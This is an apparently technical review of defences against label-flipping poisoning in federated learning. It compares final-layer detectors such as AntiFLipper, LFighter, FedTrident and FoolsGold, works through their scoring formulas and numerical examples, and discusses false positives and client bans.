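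The loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 is unsurprising given the chosen percentiles. The maximum has to lie below the median, so at least half of clients fail in every round. If 10% of clients are malicious and all of them fail, at least 44% of the honest clients fail too. The published rule for the minimum, taken literally, is stricter and lets through only about a quarter of clients. Wilkerson and colleagues acknowledge that their method excludes honest clients, but they measure only accuracy and attack success.

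*Efficient Detection of Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning Using Last Layer Biases*, by Jebreel, Blanco-Justicia and Sánchez, describes an earlier detector that used only the final layer's biases. They reported that it was faster than competing methods and about as accurate on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Its speed is less of an advantage now that other methods also use only the final layer, because comparing even the whole layer takes little time.

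### General-purpose outlier detectors

A server could also pass the final-layer updates to a standard outlier algorithm. Four common ones define "unusual" differently:

| Algorithm | How it scores a client | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Robust covariance | Distance from the centre, relative to how much typical clients vary in each direction | Honest updates form a single elliptical cloud |
| One-class support vector machine | Position relative to a boundary around most of the updates | The updates used to draw the boundary are mostly honest |
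| Isolation forest | Number of random splits needed to separate the client from the rest, with fewer meaning more unusual | Attackers are few and have unusual values in individual parameters |
| Local outlier factor | How sparse the updates are around the client, compared with those around its nearest neighbours | Attackers do not form a dense group of their own |

For robust covariance, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

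$$d_i^2 = (u_i - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (u_i - \mu)$$

where u_i is the client's update, and μ and Σ are the centre and covariance of the most typical updates. The covariance describes how the parameters vary together. With 20 clients and the 5,130 final-layer parameters of a ten-class ResNet-18, Σ has no inverse, because 20 points can vary in at most 19 independent directions. The server therefore has to compress the updates first, and a poor compression can discard the attack.

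Isolation forest does not require a matrix inverse, but it splits the clients on one randomly chosen parameter at a time. In a ten-class model, four in five splits would, on average, use parameters from rows that a single label flip does not directly affect.

Local outlier factor has trouble detecting groups of attackers that send similar updates. Suppose eight attackers send almost identical updates and the algorithm compares each client with its five nearest neighbours. Every attacker's neighbours are then other attackers, so none of them looks isolated. Clustering methods handle this case better because they look for groups instead of single outliers.

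Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp (2025), in *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning*, compared all four algorithms on MNIST with a quarter of the clients malicious. One-class support vector machines told honest from malicious clients with 97.0% accuracy, followed by isolation forest at 88.8%, local outlier factor at 87.8% and robust covariance at 81.9%. If a quarter of the test cases were malicious too, a detector that never flagged anyone would score 75%, only 6.9 percentage points below robust covariance.

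The ranking may not hold for final-layer updates. Mapakshi and colleagues gave the algorithms a few performance measures for each client, such as loss and per-class precision and recall, and tuned the algorithms using known attackers, which a server normally doesn't have. *Global Outlier Detection in a Federated Learning Setting with Isolation Forest* (2024) is even further from this use because it looks for unusual data records instead of unusual clients.

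### Scoring each update against the median

AntiFLipper, the defence of Rahman and colleagues, includes a check that uses the direction of the whole final-layer update, weights and biases together. Let δ_j be client j's update to the final layer. The server first builds a reference update δ̃ by taking the median of each parameter across all clients in the round. As long as fewer than half of the clients are malicious, every parameter of this reference lies between values that honest clients sent. The server then computes each client's similarity to the reference:

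$$s_j = \cos(\delta_j, \tilde{\delta})$$

A similarity of 0.5 might be normal in one round and very odd in another, so the server compares it with the other similarities in the same round. It measures their spread with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from the median:

$$\text{MAD}(s) = \text{median}_j \lvert s_j - \text{median}(s) \rvert$$

The score is

$$z_j = \frac{s_j - \text{median}(s)}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}(s) + 10^{-6}}$$

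The server flags client j if z_j is below −3, provided it has received at least three updates. The rule never flags a client for being unusually close to the reference.

In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the mean, so multiplying the MAD by 1/0.6745, or 1.4826, estimates the standard deviation. If honest similarities were normally distributed, about one in 740 would score below −3. Real similarities cannot exceed 1 and may be lopsided, so the actual rate can be quite different.

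Two rounds with invented numbers, each with six honest clients and one attacker, show how the check behaves. The honest clients agree closely in the first round, but their similarities are widely spread in the second, as they might be under strong label skew.

| Client | Similarity, round A | Score, round A | Similarity, round B | Score, round B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest 1 | 0.82 | 1.3 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
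| Honest 2 | 0.80 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.7 |
| Honest 3 | 0.79 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| Honest 4 | 0.78 | 0.0 | 0.30 | 0.0 |
| Honest 5 | 0.77 | −0.3 | 0.10 | −0.4 |
| Honest 6 | 0.76 | −0.7 | −0.05 | −0.8 |
| Attacker | 0.10 | −22.9 | −0.20 | −1.1 |

In round A the median similarity is 0.78. The distances from it are 0.04, 0.02, 0.01, 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.68, so their median, the MAD, is 0.02. The attacker's score is (0.10 − 0.78) / (1.4826 × 0.02), or about −22.9, and the server flags the attacker.

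In round B, the median and the MAD are both 0.30. The attacker's score is (−0.20 − 0.30) / (1.4826 × 0.30), or about −1.1, so the attacker passes, even though its update points further from the reference than in round A. No attacker could have failed the check in this round, because a score of −3 corresponds to a cosine similarity of about −1.03, and cosine similarity cannot go below −1.

The opposite error, flagging an honest client, can occur when honest clients agree too closely. In round A the cut-off corresponds to a similarity of 0.69. If the sixth honest client had a similarity of 0.68 instead of 0.76, it would score −3.4 and the server would flag it, although its update would be far closer to the reference than the attacker's. If more than half of the similarities are identical, the MAD is zero, which leaves only the 10⁻⁶ in the denominator, and a client just 0.001 below the median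 scores −1,000.

Other defences that use the same scaling avoid such tiny denominators. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) uses the standard deviation instead when the MAD is zero. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) does the same, but sets a minimum of 0.001 for the substitute. Both apply the formula to other measurements. The second uses the change in validation accuracy caused by a client's update.

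The ordinary standard deviation would be a poor choice for every round because attackers inflate it. In round A, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would score the attacker at only −2.4. No client in a group of seven can score below −2.45 this way, however extreme its value, so a cut-off of −3 would never flag anyone. The median and MAD also cope better with several attackers. If four honest clients have similarities of 0.80, 0.79, 0.78 and 0.77 and three attackers all have 0.10, each attacker scores about −15, compared with −1.2 using the mean and standard deviation. *Defending the Edge* (2025) similarly uses the median and the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the values) because they stay stable while attackers are a minority.

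The cut-off of −3 is a convention and may not suit a particular model or dataset. When Rahman and colleagues tried 2.5, 3 and 3.5 on skewed MNIST data, AntiFLipper caught every attacker each time, and the stricter settings produced a few false positives in runs without attackers. MNIST is an easy task, as they point out, so these results are weak evidence about harder ones. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* instead uses trial runs without attackers to set its cut-off so that a chosen share of honest scores exceeds it. This controls the false-positive rate directly, but only if the honest clients in the trial runs resemble the real ones.

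AntiFLipper normally combines the check with accuracy reports from the clients, but Rahman and colleagues also tested the check alone. They used CIFAR-10 at α = 1, with eight of 20 clients swapping all their labels in pairs. They excluded a client after six flags. In all three runs, the check found every attacker and excluded no honest client. The global model reached 72.2% accuracy, compared with 44.2% without a defence.

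The system may exclude at most 40% of the clients, which is exactly eight, so once it had excluded all eight attackers it could not exclude any honest clients. This makes the perfect false-positive rate less impressive. Finding all eight is still strong evidence that flipped labels change the direction of the final-layer update, at least under moderate skew. At α = 0.1 the check found only 4% of the attackers, because the honest clients' similarities were already widely spread, as in round B.

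## Grouping clients by the similarity of their final layers

When several attackers flip the same labels, their final-layer updates can be very similar. Clustering methods use this similarity by sorting clients into groups with similar final-layer updates and rejecting one of the groups. Scores based on distance from the median do not use it, because they evaluate each client separately.

### Attackers with one goal

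Attackers who relabel dogs as cats all push the dog and cat rows of the final layer the same way. Each attacker's update to these rows therefore has a shared part and a part that depends on the attacker's own pictures and their order in training. Honest updates also have a shared part, but it is usually smaller.

Suppose the shared part has length m and the individual part has length s. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the cosine similarity of two clients in the same group is roughly

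$$\cos = \frac{m^2}{m^2 + s^2}$$

If m and s are both 1, as they might be for honest clients, the similarity is 0.5 and the angle between two updates is 60 degrees. If attackers have the same s but an m of 3, the similarity is 0.9 and the angle is 26 degrees. The straight-line distance between two updates from the same group is 1.4 in both cases, because subtracting one update from the other removes the shared part. In this example, the attackers form a dense group only if the server measures angles.

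When Jebreel and colleagues plotted the source and target rows, the updates generally formed two clusters, and the attackers' cluster was denser.

A clustering algorithm doesn't identify which group is malicious, so the server has to decide. Most defences assume an honest majority, which suggests rejecting the smaller group. *FLAME* (2021), a defence against backdoors, describes an attack that evades this rule. Some of the malicious clients plant the backdoor while others send random models as decoys. An algorithm limited to two groups may put the decoys in one group and everyone else in the other, so the server removes the decoys and keeps the backdoor. Rejecting the denser group instead requires no assumption about how many clients are malicious, but it fails when the honest clients' updates are more similar to each other than the malicious clients' updates are.

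### LFighter

Jebreel and colleagues took both size and density into account in a defence that they later called LFighter. In each round, the server first looks for the two classes under attack. It measures the length of every class row in every client's final-layer gradient g, which it estimates by dividing the update by the learning rate and reversing its sign. It then adds up the lengths for each class c over all clients k:

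$$R_c = \sum_k \lVert g_{k,c} \rVert$$

The two classes with the largest totals are the suspected source and target.

This step works only if there are enough attackers to raise the totals. In the controlled comparison, one client trained with true labels and then with false ones. The source and target rows each had a typical length of 16.5 in the honest run, compared with 19.6 for the other rows. In the poisoned run, the lengths were 45.6 and 23.3 respectively. If every client behaved like this one, the attacked rows would have the larger totals only when more than about 12% of clients were malicious. The real threshold is probably lower, because an attack also lengthens honest clients' gradients in the attacked rows, and these rows already stood out when 10% of clients were malicious.

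The server then runs k-means on the two chosen rows. The algorithm starts with two centres, assigns each client to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its clients, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

To choose between the clusters, the server finds each client's largest angle to any other client in its cluster. The average of these angles measures the cluster's spread. The server multiplies the spread by the cluster's share of all n clients and rejects the cluster with the lower result. For a cluster C, this gives

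$$\text{score}(C) = \frac{|C|}{n} \cdot \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} \max_{j \in C} \theta_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in C} \max_{j \in C} \theta_{ij}$$

where θ_ij is the angle between clients i and j. The size of the cluster cancels, so the server is really comparing the totals of the largest angles.

Suppose 20 clients include eight attackers, whose largest angles average 40 degrees, and 12 honest clients, whose largest angles average 70. The attackers score 0.4 × 40 = 16 and the honest clients 0.6 × 70 = 42, so the server rejects the attackers. With 12 attackers and eight honest clients, the scores would be 24 and 28, and the server would still reject the attackers despite their majority. The rule fails when honest clients are very alike. Four attackers with an average of 80 degrees would score 16, and 16 honest clients with an average of 15 would score 12, so the server would reject every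 honest client.

A cluster with one client has no angles between clients, and the published procedure gives it a score of zero. The server therefore always rejects a client that k-means leaves on its own. This works against a lone attacker, but k-means compares distances, so an honest client with an unusually long update can end up alone in one of the two clusters. All the attackers would then be in the other cluster, which the server accepts. An attacker who controls several clients and can write their parameters could cause this on purpose by making one of them the outlier that the server rejects.

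### Clients that hold a single class

Two clusters are not enough when each client holds examples of only one class. Jebreel and colleagues gave each of 100 clients a single MNIST digit. Ten clients held 7s, and four of those clients relabelled their 7s as 1s. The clients with each digit formed a separate cluster. The four attackers lay very close to the honest clients with 1s, because both groups were training the model to answer "1".

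For this case LFighter instead uses HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions into clusters, without needing the number of clusters in advance, and marks the remaining points as outliers. The server runs it on the two longest rows of each client's final-layer gradient and accepts clusters of two or more clients. It then averages the final-layer gradients within each cluster and finds the longest row of the average, which should belong to the class that the cluster is training on. If two clusters have the same longest row, one of them probably contains attackers, and the server rejects the smaller. It also rejects every outlier, in order to catch attackers who act alone, but this may also exclude an honest client that is the only one holding its class.

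The server has to know which procedure to use. Jebreel and colleagues suggest that it examine the shape of the clusters, ask the clients which classes they hold, or check the signs of the bias gradients, which they expect to be negative for classes a client holds and positive for the rest. The sign rule works for a client with one class but not for mixed data. If the model gives cats an average probability of 10% across a client's examples and only 5% of those examples are cats, the client's bias gradient for cats is positive even though it holds some.

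The two procedures also allow different numbers of attackers. With evenly divided or moderately skewed data, at most half of the clients that hold the source class may be attackers. With one class per client, there must be fewer attackers than clients that hold the target class. In the MNIST example, nine of the ten clients with 7s could be malicious, since ten others hold 1s. The server can't check either condition because it doesn't see the clients' data.

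### LFighter's original results

Jebreel and colleagues tested the defence with 0% to 50% of clients malicious. They used 100 clients for MNIST and 20 each for CIFAR-10 and IMDB film reviews. The attackers relabelled 7s as 1s in MNIST, dogs as cats in CIFAR-10, and positive reviews as negative in IMDB. Every client took part in every round.

On evenly divided CIFAR-10 data, they state that the method excluded all the attackers and kept all the honest clients, even when half the clients were malicious. They also report no false positives with one digit per client. They do not tabulate detection rates, but they give the coefficient of variation of source-class recall, which is the standard deviation of recall over the training rounds divided by its mean. A low value means recall stayed fairly steady. The coefficient is above zero even without an attack, partly because recall rises as the model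 learns.

| Data | Averaging, no attack | Averaging, 40% malicious | LFighter, no attack | LFighter, 40% malicious | LFighter, 50% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, even | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| MNIST, α = 1 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| MNIST, one digit per client | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10, even | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, α = 1 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
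| IMDB, even | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

With 40% of clients malicious, LFighter kept recall almost as steady as without an attack in five of the six tests. The exception was MNIST at α = 1, where it barely improved on plain averaging. On evenly divided CIFAR-10, the coefficient increased from 0.14 to 0.24 when the share of attackers rose from 40% to 50%. Some attackers may therefore not have been excluded in some rounds, despite the statement that exclusion was perfect.

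Rahman and colleagues later tested LFighter against attackers who swapped the labels of all ten CIFAR-10 classes in pairs. LFighter caught every attacker when the data was divided evenly among clients, but only 46% of them when the division was uneven (α = 1).

### FedTrident

FedTrident, Liu and Papadimitratos's defence for road-surface classification, follows the same plan but chooses the rows differently. A row can have a large total simply because every client is still learning that class, so FedTrident also measures how much the clients' updates to the row differ in direction.

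Let u_{k,c} be client k's update to the row of class c, and ū_c the average of these updates over the n clients in the round. The disagreement and the final score of the row are

$$D_c = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \cos(u_{k,c}, \bar{u}_c), \qquad S_c = (1 + D_c)\sum_k \lVert u_{k,c} \rVert$$

Suppose ten clients all move one row by 10 in the same direction. Its total length is 100, its disagreement is 0 and its score is 100. They move another row by 8 each, seven in one direction and three in the opposite direction. The average cosine is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4, so the disagreement is 0.6 and the score is 80 × 1.6 = 128. LFighter would rank the first row higher, while FedTrident ranks the second higher. However, FedTrident sets the disagreement to zero if the updates cancel almost completely, so a row that two equal groups move in opposite directions gets no bonus, even though the clients disagree strongly.

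The server takes the two rows with the highest scores and fits a Gaussian mixture model to them. The model treats the clients as points drawn from two bell-shaped clouds, estimates the centre and spread of each, and gives every client a probability of belonging to either. Liu and Papadimitratos prefer it to k-means because the probabilities express uncertainty about borderline clients. The server still places each client in one of two groups and rejects the denser group, whatever its size. Liu and Papadimitratos give no formula for density. As with robust covariance, 20 clients are too few to determine the full shape of either cloud, so the fit also needs a simplifying assumption, such as treating the parameters as independent.

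The FedTrident experiments used photographs from vehicle-mounted cameras and three tasks: classifying the friction, material or unevenness of the road. In each round, 20 of 100 vehicles took part. The data had moderate skew (α = 1), and 30% of the vehicles relabelled a hazardous surface as a safer one, such as water as dry. The researchers trained six networks on each task and compared FedTrident with plain averaging and seven other defences.

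FedTrident had the highest source-class recall and the lowest attack success rate in all 18 combinations of network and task. On average, it raised recall by 9.49 percentage points and lowered attack success by 4.47 points compared with the best alternative. Its recall averaged 81.1% and attack success 3.4%, compared with 76.3% and 5.2% for plain averaging with no attack. In a harder test that combined the three tasks into 27 classes, FedTrident reached 74.4% recall and 0.6% attack success, close to the attack-free results, so picking out two rows still worked among 27.

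Clustering accounts for only part of these gains. FedTrident also keeps a rating for each client, excludes those with low ratings, and subtracts their past updates from the global model. Liu and Papadimitratos tested the clustering step without these additions. The table shows their results for two of the networks, EfficientNet-B1 and DeiT-Tiny, averaged over the three tasks. DEFEND is their earlier system, which also excludes clients but chooses rows by length alone.

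| Defence | Source-class recall | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 35.4% |
| FedTrident's clustering step alone | 70.1% | 9.7% |
| DEFEND, complete | 80.7% | 5.7% |

Clustering alone repairs most of the damage, but it does worse than the full DEFEND method. No test changes only the rule for choosing rows, so the comparison doesn't show whether FedTrident's rule is better than DEFEND's.

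Subtracting past updates may also explain why FedTrident can achieve higher recall than training without attackers. For ResNet-18 on the friction task, recall was 61.0% with clustering alone, 75.0% when the server also excluded clients, and 88.0% with the complete system, compared with 72.3% without an attack. Removing the attackers' old contributions probably overcorrects, making the model more likely to predict the source class than it would be after honest training.

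### When nobody attacks

K-means with two clusters returns two groups even if all the clients are honest, and LFighter then rejects one group. In the earlier example with 12 closely grouped clients and eight scattered ones, it would reject the 12. If all 20 were honest, that would be a false-positive rate of 60%. FedTrident's mixture model also normally divides the clients.

Rejecting honest clients does little harm if the data is evenly divided. Chance then largely determines the groups, so different clients drop out in different rounds and the remaining ones still cover every class. This fits LFighter's results without an attack, where source-class recall was about as steady as with plain averaging. Skewed data is riskier because the groups may follow the clients' class mixes, and the server could reject the same kind of client every time. In *EnCAgg*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026)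 write that methods with a fixed number of clusters often lose honest gradients when clients hold different data. Their method uses density-based clustering and tries to keep outliers that may be honest, whereas LFighter's procedure for single-class clients rejects all outliers.

Another solution is to test whether the clients form more than one group before rejecting any. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) describes FLDetector, which compares each client's update with a prediction based on earlier rounds. FLDetector estimates the number of clusters with the gap statistic, which checks whether dividing the clients reduces their spread more than dividing random points without clusters would. It splits the clients only if the estimate is above one.

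*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) uses a simpler test with a two-component Gaussian mixture. The server computes one number for each client and flags nobody if the gap between the two cluster averages is smaller than the standard deviation within each cluster. The same test would be useless after k-means. If the numbers follow a single normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, k-means splits them at the mean into two halves whose averages are 1.6 apart. The standard deviation within each half is only 0.6, so the halves pass as separate groups. A mixture model can avoid this because its two clusters may overlap.

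*FLAME* clusters whole models with HDBSCAN, which determines the number of clusters from the data, partly to reduce false positives. With 40% of clients malicious and evenly divided data, Rahman and colleagues found that FLAME caught every attacker but still rejected 8% of honest clients on CIFAR-10 and 11% on MNIST.

### FoolsGold

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, consider an attacker who registers many false clients, known as sybils, which may outnumber the honest ones. The researchers began with ten honest clients, each holding images of a different MNIST digit. Adding one sybil with 1s labelled as 7s made the global model classify 35.9% of 1s as 7s. Two sybils raised this to 96.2%, because they outweighed the only honest client with 1s.

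The FoolsGold defence gives each client a weight between 0 and 1 rather than sorting clients into groups. It lowers a client's weight if the client's final-layer update is too similar to another client's. The server computes the cosine similarity between every pair of clients' updates and records each client's highest value, v_i. An optional version compares the sums of each client's updates over all rounds so far.

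An honest client may resemble an attacker by chance, so the next step, called pardoning, reduces some of the similarities. If v_j is larger than v_i, the server multiplies client i's similarity to client j by v_i/v_j. Client j, which has the closer match elsewhere, keeps its full similarity to client i. Each client's provisional weight α_i is 1 minus its highest remaining similarity, and the server divides all the weights by the largest so that at least one client has a weight of 1.

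The last step pushes the weights towards 0 or 1 with the logit function:

$$\alpha_i' = \kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\right)$$

The server sets results below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. At κ = 1, the value used in the experiments, provisional weights below 0.38 become 0 and those above 0.62 become 1. Otherwise, small weights would add up, and 990 false clients with a weight of 0.01 each would have almost as much influence as ten honest clients.

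In a hypothetical round with four clients, two attackers have a similarity of 0.95 to each other. Honest client A has a similarity of 0.5 to both attackers, and honest client B has a similarity of 0.1 to each of the other three.

| Client | Highest similarity | After pardoning | Weight before logit | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Honest A | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 1 |
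| Honest B | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1 |

Without pardoning, client A would have a final weight of 0.72.

In the most extreme test, ten honest clients faced 990 false clients that relabelled 1s as 7s. FoolsGold prevented the attack and kept accuracy high, but the attack succeeded when Fung and colleagues removed the logit step. In a smaller test with five false clients, they tried every pair of source and target digits, and attack success never exceeded 2%. No defence that relies on an honest majority could handle the larger attack. However, the honest clients each held examples of only one digit, which is close to ideal for FoolsGold because honest updates then have little in common.

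FoolsGold did worst against a lone attacker, because there was no other attacker for it to resemble. If the honest clients are alike, FoolsGold can even give the attacker more weight than them. Suppose ten honest clients have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, and the attacker has a similarity of 0.3 to each of them. Pardoning lowers the attacker's highest similarity to 0.1, so its provisional weight is 0.9, while each honest client gets 0.1. After the remaining steps, the attacker has a weight of 1 and every honest client has 0. Fung and colleagues recommend adding a defence against small numbers of attackers. They combined FoolsGold with Multi-Krum, which removes the updates furthest from their neighbours, and stopped a lone attacker and five false clients acting at the same time.

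A lone attacker can also cause false positives. In a test on network traffic, FoolsGold penalised an honest client for its similarity to the only attacker. In another test, a single client planted a backdoor that made MNIST digits with a white pixel come out as 7s. The attack failed completely, but overall accuracy fell below 80% because the model rarely predicted 7. This probably happened because the attacker and the honest client with 7s were both training the row for 7, so FoolsGold treated them as colluding. When LFighter's procedure for single-class clients finds the same similarity, it rejects the smaller cluster.

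The evidence on whether FoolsGold works when honest clients are similar is mixed. Fung and colleagues varied how much data the clients had in common, up to a fully even split, and attack success stayed below 1% on MNIST and on a set of faces. But when Jebreel and colleagues divided MNIST evenly, FoolsGold penalised honest clients and let attackers' updates through. With 40% of clients malicious, its coefficient of variation of source-class recall was 6.39, compared with 0.31 for plain averaging. The amount of local training may explain the difference. In Fung and colleagues' basic set-up, clients sent an update after each batch of 50 images, so honest updates differed by chance. Jebreel and colleagues' clients trained on all their images three times before sending an update, which averages out much of that variation.

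### Few, dense or alike

Rejecting the smaller group assumes that attackers are the minority. FedTrident assumes that they form the denser of two groups, and FoolsGold assumes that they are more alike than honest clients are. LFighter combines size and density, so it can still identify a large group of attackers if the group is very dense. The table shows the results of the three simpler rules for 20 clients, assuming that clustering perfectly separates attackers from honest clients.

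| Clients | Smaller group rejected | Denser group rejected | Similar clients given less weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 attackers with one goal, 16 varied honest clients | Attackers | Attackers | Attackers |
| 12 attackers with one goal, 8 varied honest clients | Honest clients | Attackers | Attackers |
| 4 attackers with different goals, 16 very similar honest clients | Attackers | Honest clients | Honest clients |
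| No attackers, 8 very similar and 12 varied honest clients | The 8 similar clients | The 8 similar clients | The 8 similar clients |

Whether to trust the largest group or suspect the most similar clients depends partly on who can join. If the server admits only a known set of hospitals, there is good reason to expect most clients to be honest. If anyone can register clients for free, a group's size is weak evidence that its members are honest, and similarity is better evidence of an attack. But similarity works only if honest clients differ from one another more than attackers do, and the server can't inspect the clients' data to check this.

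## Combining scores over many rounds to exclude a client

When an update looks poisoned, the server can drop the update or ban the client. A dropped update is left out of that round's average, but the client can try again in the next round. A banned client takes no further part in training, so banning an honest client by mistake loses all its later contributions rather than one round of work.

If the server only drops the updates it flags, an attacker can try again every round. With a detector that catches nine out of ten of an attacker's updates, about ten poisoned updates still reach the global model over 100 rounds. If the server also bans clients after six detections, the attacker lasts fewer than seven rounds on average and gets less than one update through. When Liu and Papadimitratos added bans to FedTrident's clustering step, source-class recall rose by an average of 11.3 percentage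 points and attack success fell by 4.6.

*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) gives suspicious clients less weight for several rounds rather than excluding them. It identifies them by abrupt changes in the losses they report and does not use the final layer.

### How false positives accumulate

Suppose a detector flags each honest client in 1% of rounds, and its errors are independent. The probability that it flags a particular client at least once in 100 rounds is

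$$1 - 0.99^{100} = 0.634$$

A server that banned clients at the first flag would lose almost two thirds of the honest ones. Waiting for more flags helps, but the right number depends on how long training lasts:

| Flags needed for a ban | Honest clients banned after 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 8% | 99.7% |
| 6 | 0.05% | 93% |

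It is optimistic to assume that errors are independent from round to round. Errors due to chance, such as the order of the training examples, average out over many rounds, but errors due to the client's data can persist because the data may hardly change during training. For example, an honest client whose pictures are nearly all of ships can send an unusual update every round.

Suppose there are 20 honest clients, and the detector flags one of them in 20% of rounds and never flags the other 19. The average false-positive rate is still 1%, but a rule that bans a client after six flags would ban that one after about 30 rounds, and a higher limit would only delay the ban.

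The experiments of Rahman and colleagues offer weak evidence that an honest client's false flags are not independent from round to round. On CIFAR-10 with strong skew (α = 0.1) and no attackers, AntiFLipper's final-layer check flagged 0.6% of updates. If errors were independent, only about one honest client in 29,000 would collect six flags in 100 rounds and be banned. Used alone in the same setting, the check banned about 2% of honest clients, which corresponds to one client out of 60 over three runs. The evidence is weak because it rests on a single ban, and the check may have flagged more updates in those runs. But with independent errors, a ban among 60 clients would be likely only if the flag rate were about 2%, more than three times the measured rate.

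### AntiFLipper: six flags and a cap

Starting in the third round, AntiFLipper gives a client a flag whenever the client fails the final-layer check or its trust falls below 5% of an equal share. Trust is a running score that also sets the client's weight in the average. It rises or falls depending on how the client's reported accuracy compares with the accuracy expected from the client's mix of labels. If the client fails the final-layer check, the server treats its accuracy result as the worst of the round.

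The server bans a client at six flags, so the earliest possible ban is in the eighth round. On CIFAR-10 at α = 1, with eight of 20 clients malicious, AntiFLipper had banned every attacker by round 15 on average. The server includes an attacker's updates in the average until it bans the attacker, but gives them less weight as the attacker's trust falls.

Six flags are not always independent evidence, because the same earlier reports can keep causing flags. Trust changes in proportion to the square of the client's distance from the average result, so results near the average barely change it. A client whose trust has fallen almost to zero can therefore send normal reports and still be flagged every round. Flags also never expire, so at the measured rate of 0.6%, an honest client would collect six on average in 1,000 rounds, which is ten times the length of the CIFAR-10 runs.

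AntiFLipper caps bans at 40% of clients to limit the damage from mistakes. If too many clients reach six flags, it bans those with the lowest trust first. Rahman and colleagues tested the cap on a version that judged clients by their raw accuracy reports, with strong skew and no attackers. On average, this version banned 18.3 of the 20 honest clients without the cap and eight with it. Accuracy was 16.3% without the cap and 16.8% with it, compared with 57.6% for plain averaging. The cap probably improved accuracy so little because the same misleading reports still set the weights of the remaining clients.

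When there are many attackers, a cap on bans also makes each mistaken ban more harmful. With eight attackers among 20 clients and a cap of eight bans, banning one honest client leaves at least one attacker in until the end. With fewer attackers, the method can ban some honest clients and still remove every attacker. When 10% to 30% of clients were malicious, AntiFLipper caught every attacker but in some runs also banned one or two honest clients, which was up to 14% of the honest clients. That maximum matches two of the 14 honest clients in the runs with six attackers, which is the most the cap allows once all six attackers are banned.

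### FedTrident: ratings that can recover

FedTrident gives each client a rating between 0 and 1, starting at 0.80. When the clustering step accepts a client's update, the rating rises by 0.05. When the clustering step rejects an update, the server drops it and lowers the client's rating by 0.15 times the number of rejections in a row. The server excludes a client when its rating reaches zero.

Three rejections in a row take a new client's rating from 0.80 to 0.65, 0.35 and then zero. A perfect rating reaches zero after four. An isolated rejection does much less harm, since three accepted updates make up for it. If rejections are independent, a client's rating rises on average as long as the server rejects fewer than about a fifth of its updates, although an unlucky streak can still get it banned.

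The chance to recover also helps attackers who poison only some rounds. If the server alternately rejected and accepted an attacker's updates, the attacker would last for 15 appearances. In the experiments, the server picked 20 of 100 clients in each of 60 rounds, so a client appeared about 12 times, and such an attacker would usually have escaped a ban. The server would still have dropped the updates it recognised as poisoned.

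After a ban, FedTrident tries to undo the client's past influence. If u_{a,t} is an accepted update from client a in round t, the server changes the global parameters w to

$$w' = w - \frac{1}{M_a}\sum_t u_{a,t}$$

where M_a is the average number of accepted clients in those rounds. This correction applies to the whole model, although the detection step uses only two rows of the final layer. The server needs to store only one running total per client. For 100 clients and the 42.65 MB ResNet-18 in the experiments, that takes about 4.3 GB.

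Subtracting a banned client's past updates only approximates training without that client, because each accepted update also changed the starting point for everyone's later training. Suppose the attacker raised a parameter by 1 and honest clients later lowered it by 0.7. Subtracting the full 1 leaves the parameter 0.7 too low. Liu and Papadimitratos expect the approximation to work better when the ban comes early, before these effects build up. In their tests, the correction raised source-class recall by another 4.8 points on average and lowered attack success by 2.7 points. But if the banned client was honest, the subtraction removes useful training.

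### Checking for an attack before filtering

Filtering in every round can discard honest updates even when nobody is attacking. In *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, Han, Buyukates and colleagues (2023) therefore first test for signs of an attack.

The first stage compares each client's model with the previous global model and with the model the same client sent in the previous round, using cosine similarity. If any similarity is below a threshold, the server moves on to the second stage. It always does so in the first round, when it has no earlier models to compare. The second stage measures the distance d_i between each client's model and the previous global model, and drops the client's update if

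$$d_i > \mu + \lambda\sigma$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances in that round. The server bans nobody.

At the usual setting, λ = 0.5, about 31% of honest clients would exceed the cut-off if their distances follow a normal distribution, so the method depends on the first stage to keep attack-free rounds from reaching the second. With ten clients, four of them malicious, and a similarity threshold of 0.5, the first stage correctly classified at least 93% of rounds as attacked or attack-free. If it raised a false alarm in 7% of attack-free rounds, the server would drop about 2% of honest updates in a run without attackers. For label flipping, Han and colleagues used λ = 2, which would remove only about 2% of honest clients in each round that reached the second stage.

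These results concern whole models or, when the server needs to save storage and computation, the second-to-last layer, so they do not show how well the method would work on the final layer. Comparing models instead of updates also makes small changes hard to see. If an attacker poisons steadily from the start, its models may be as similar to its earlier ones as an honest client's are. Han and colleagues assume that attackers do not adapt to the defence.

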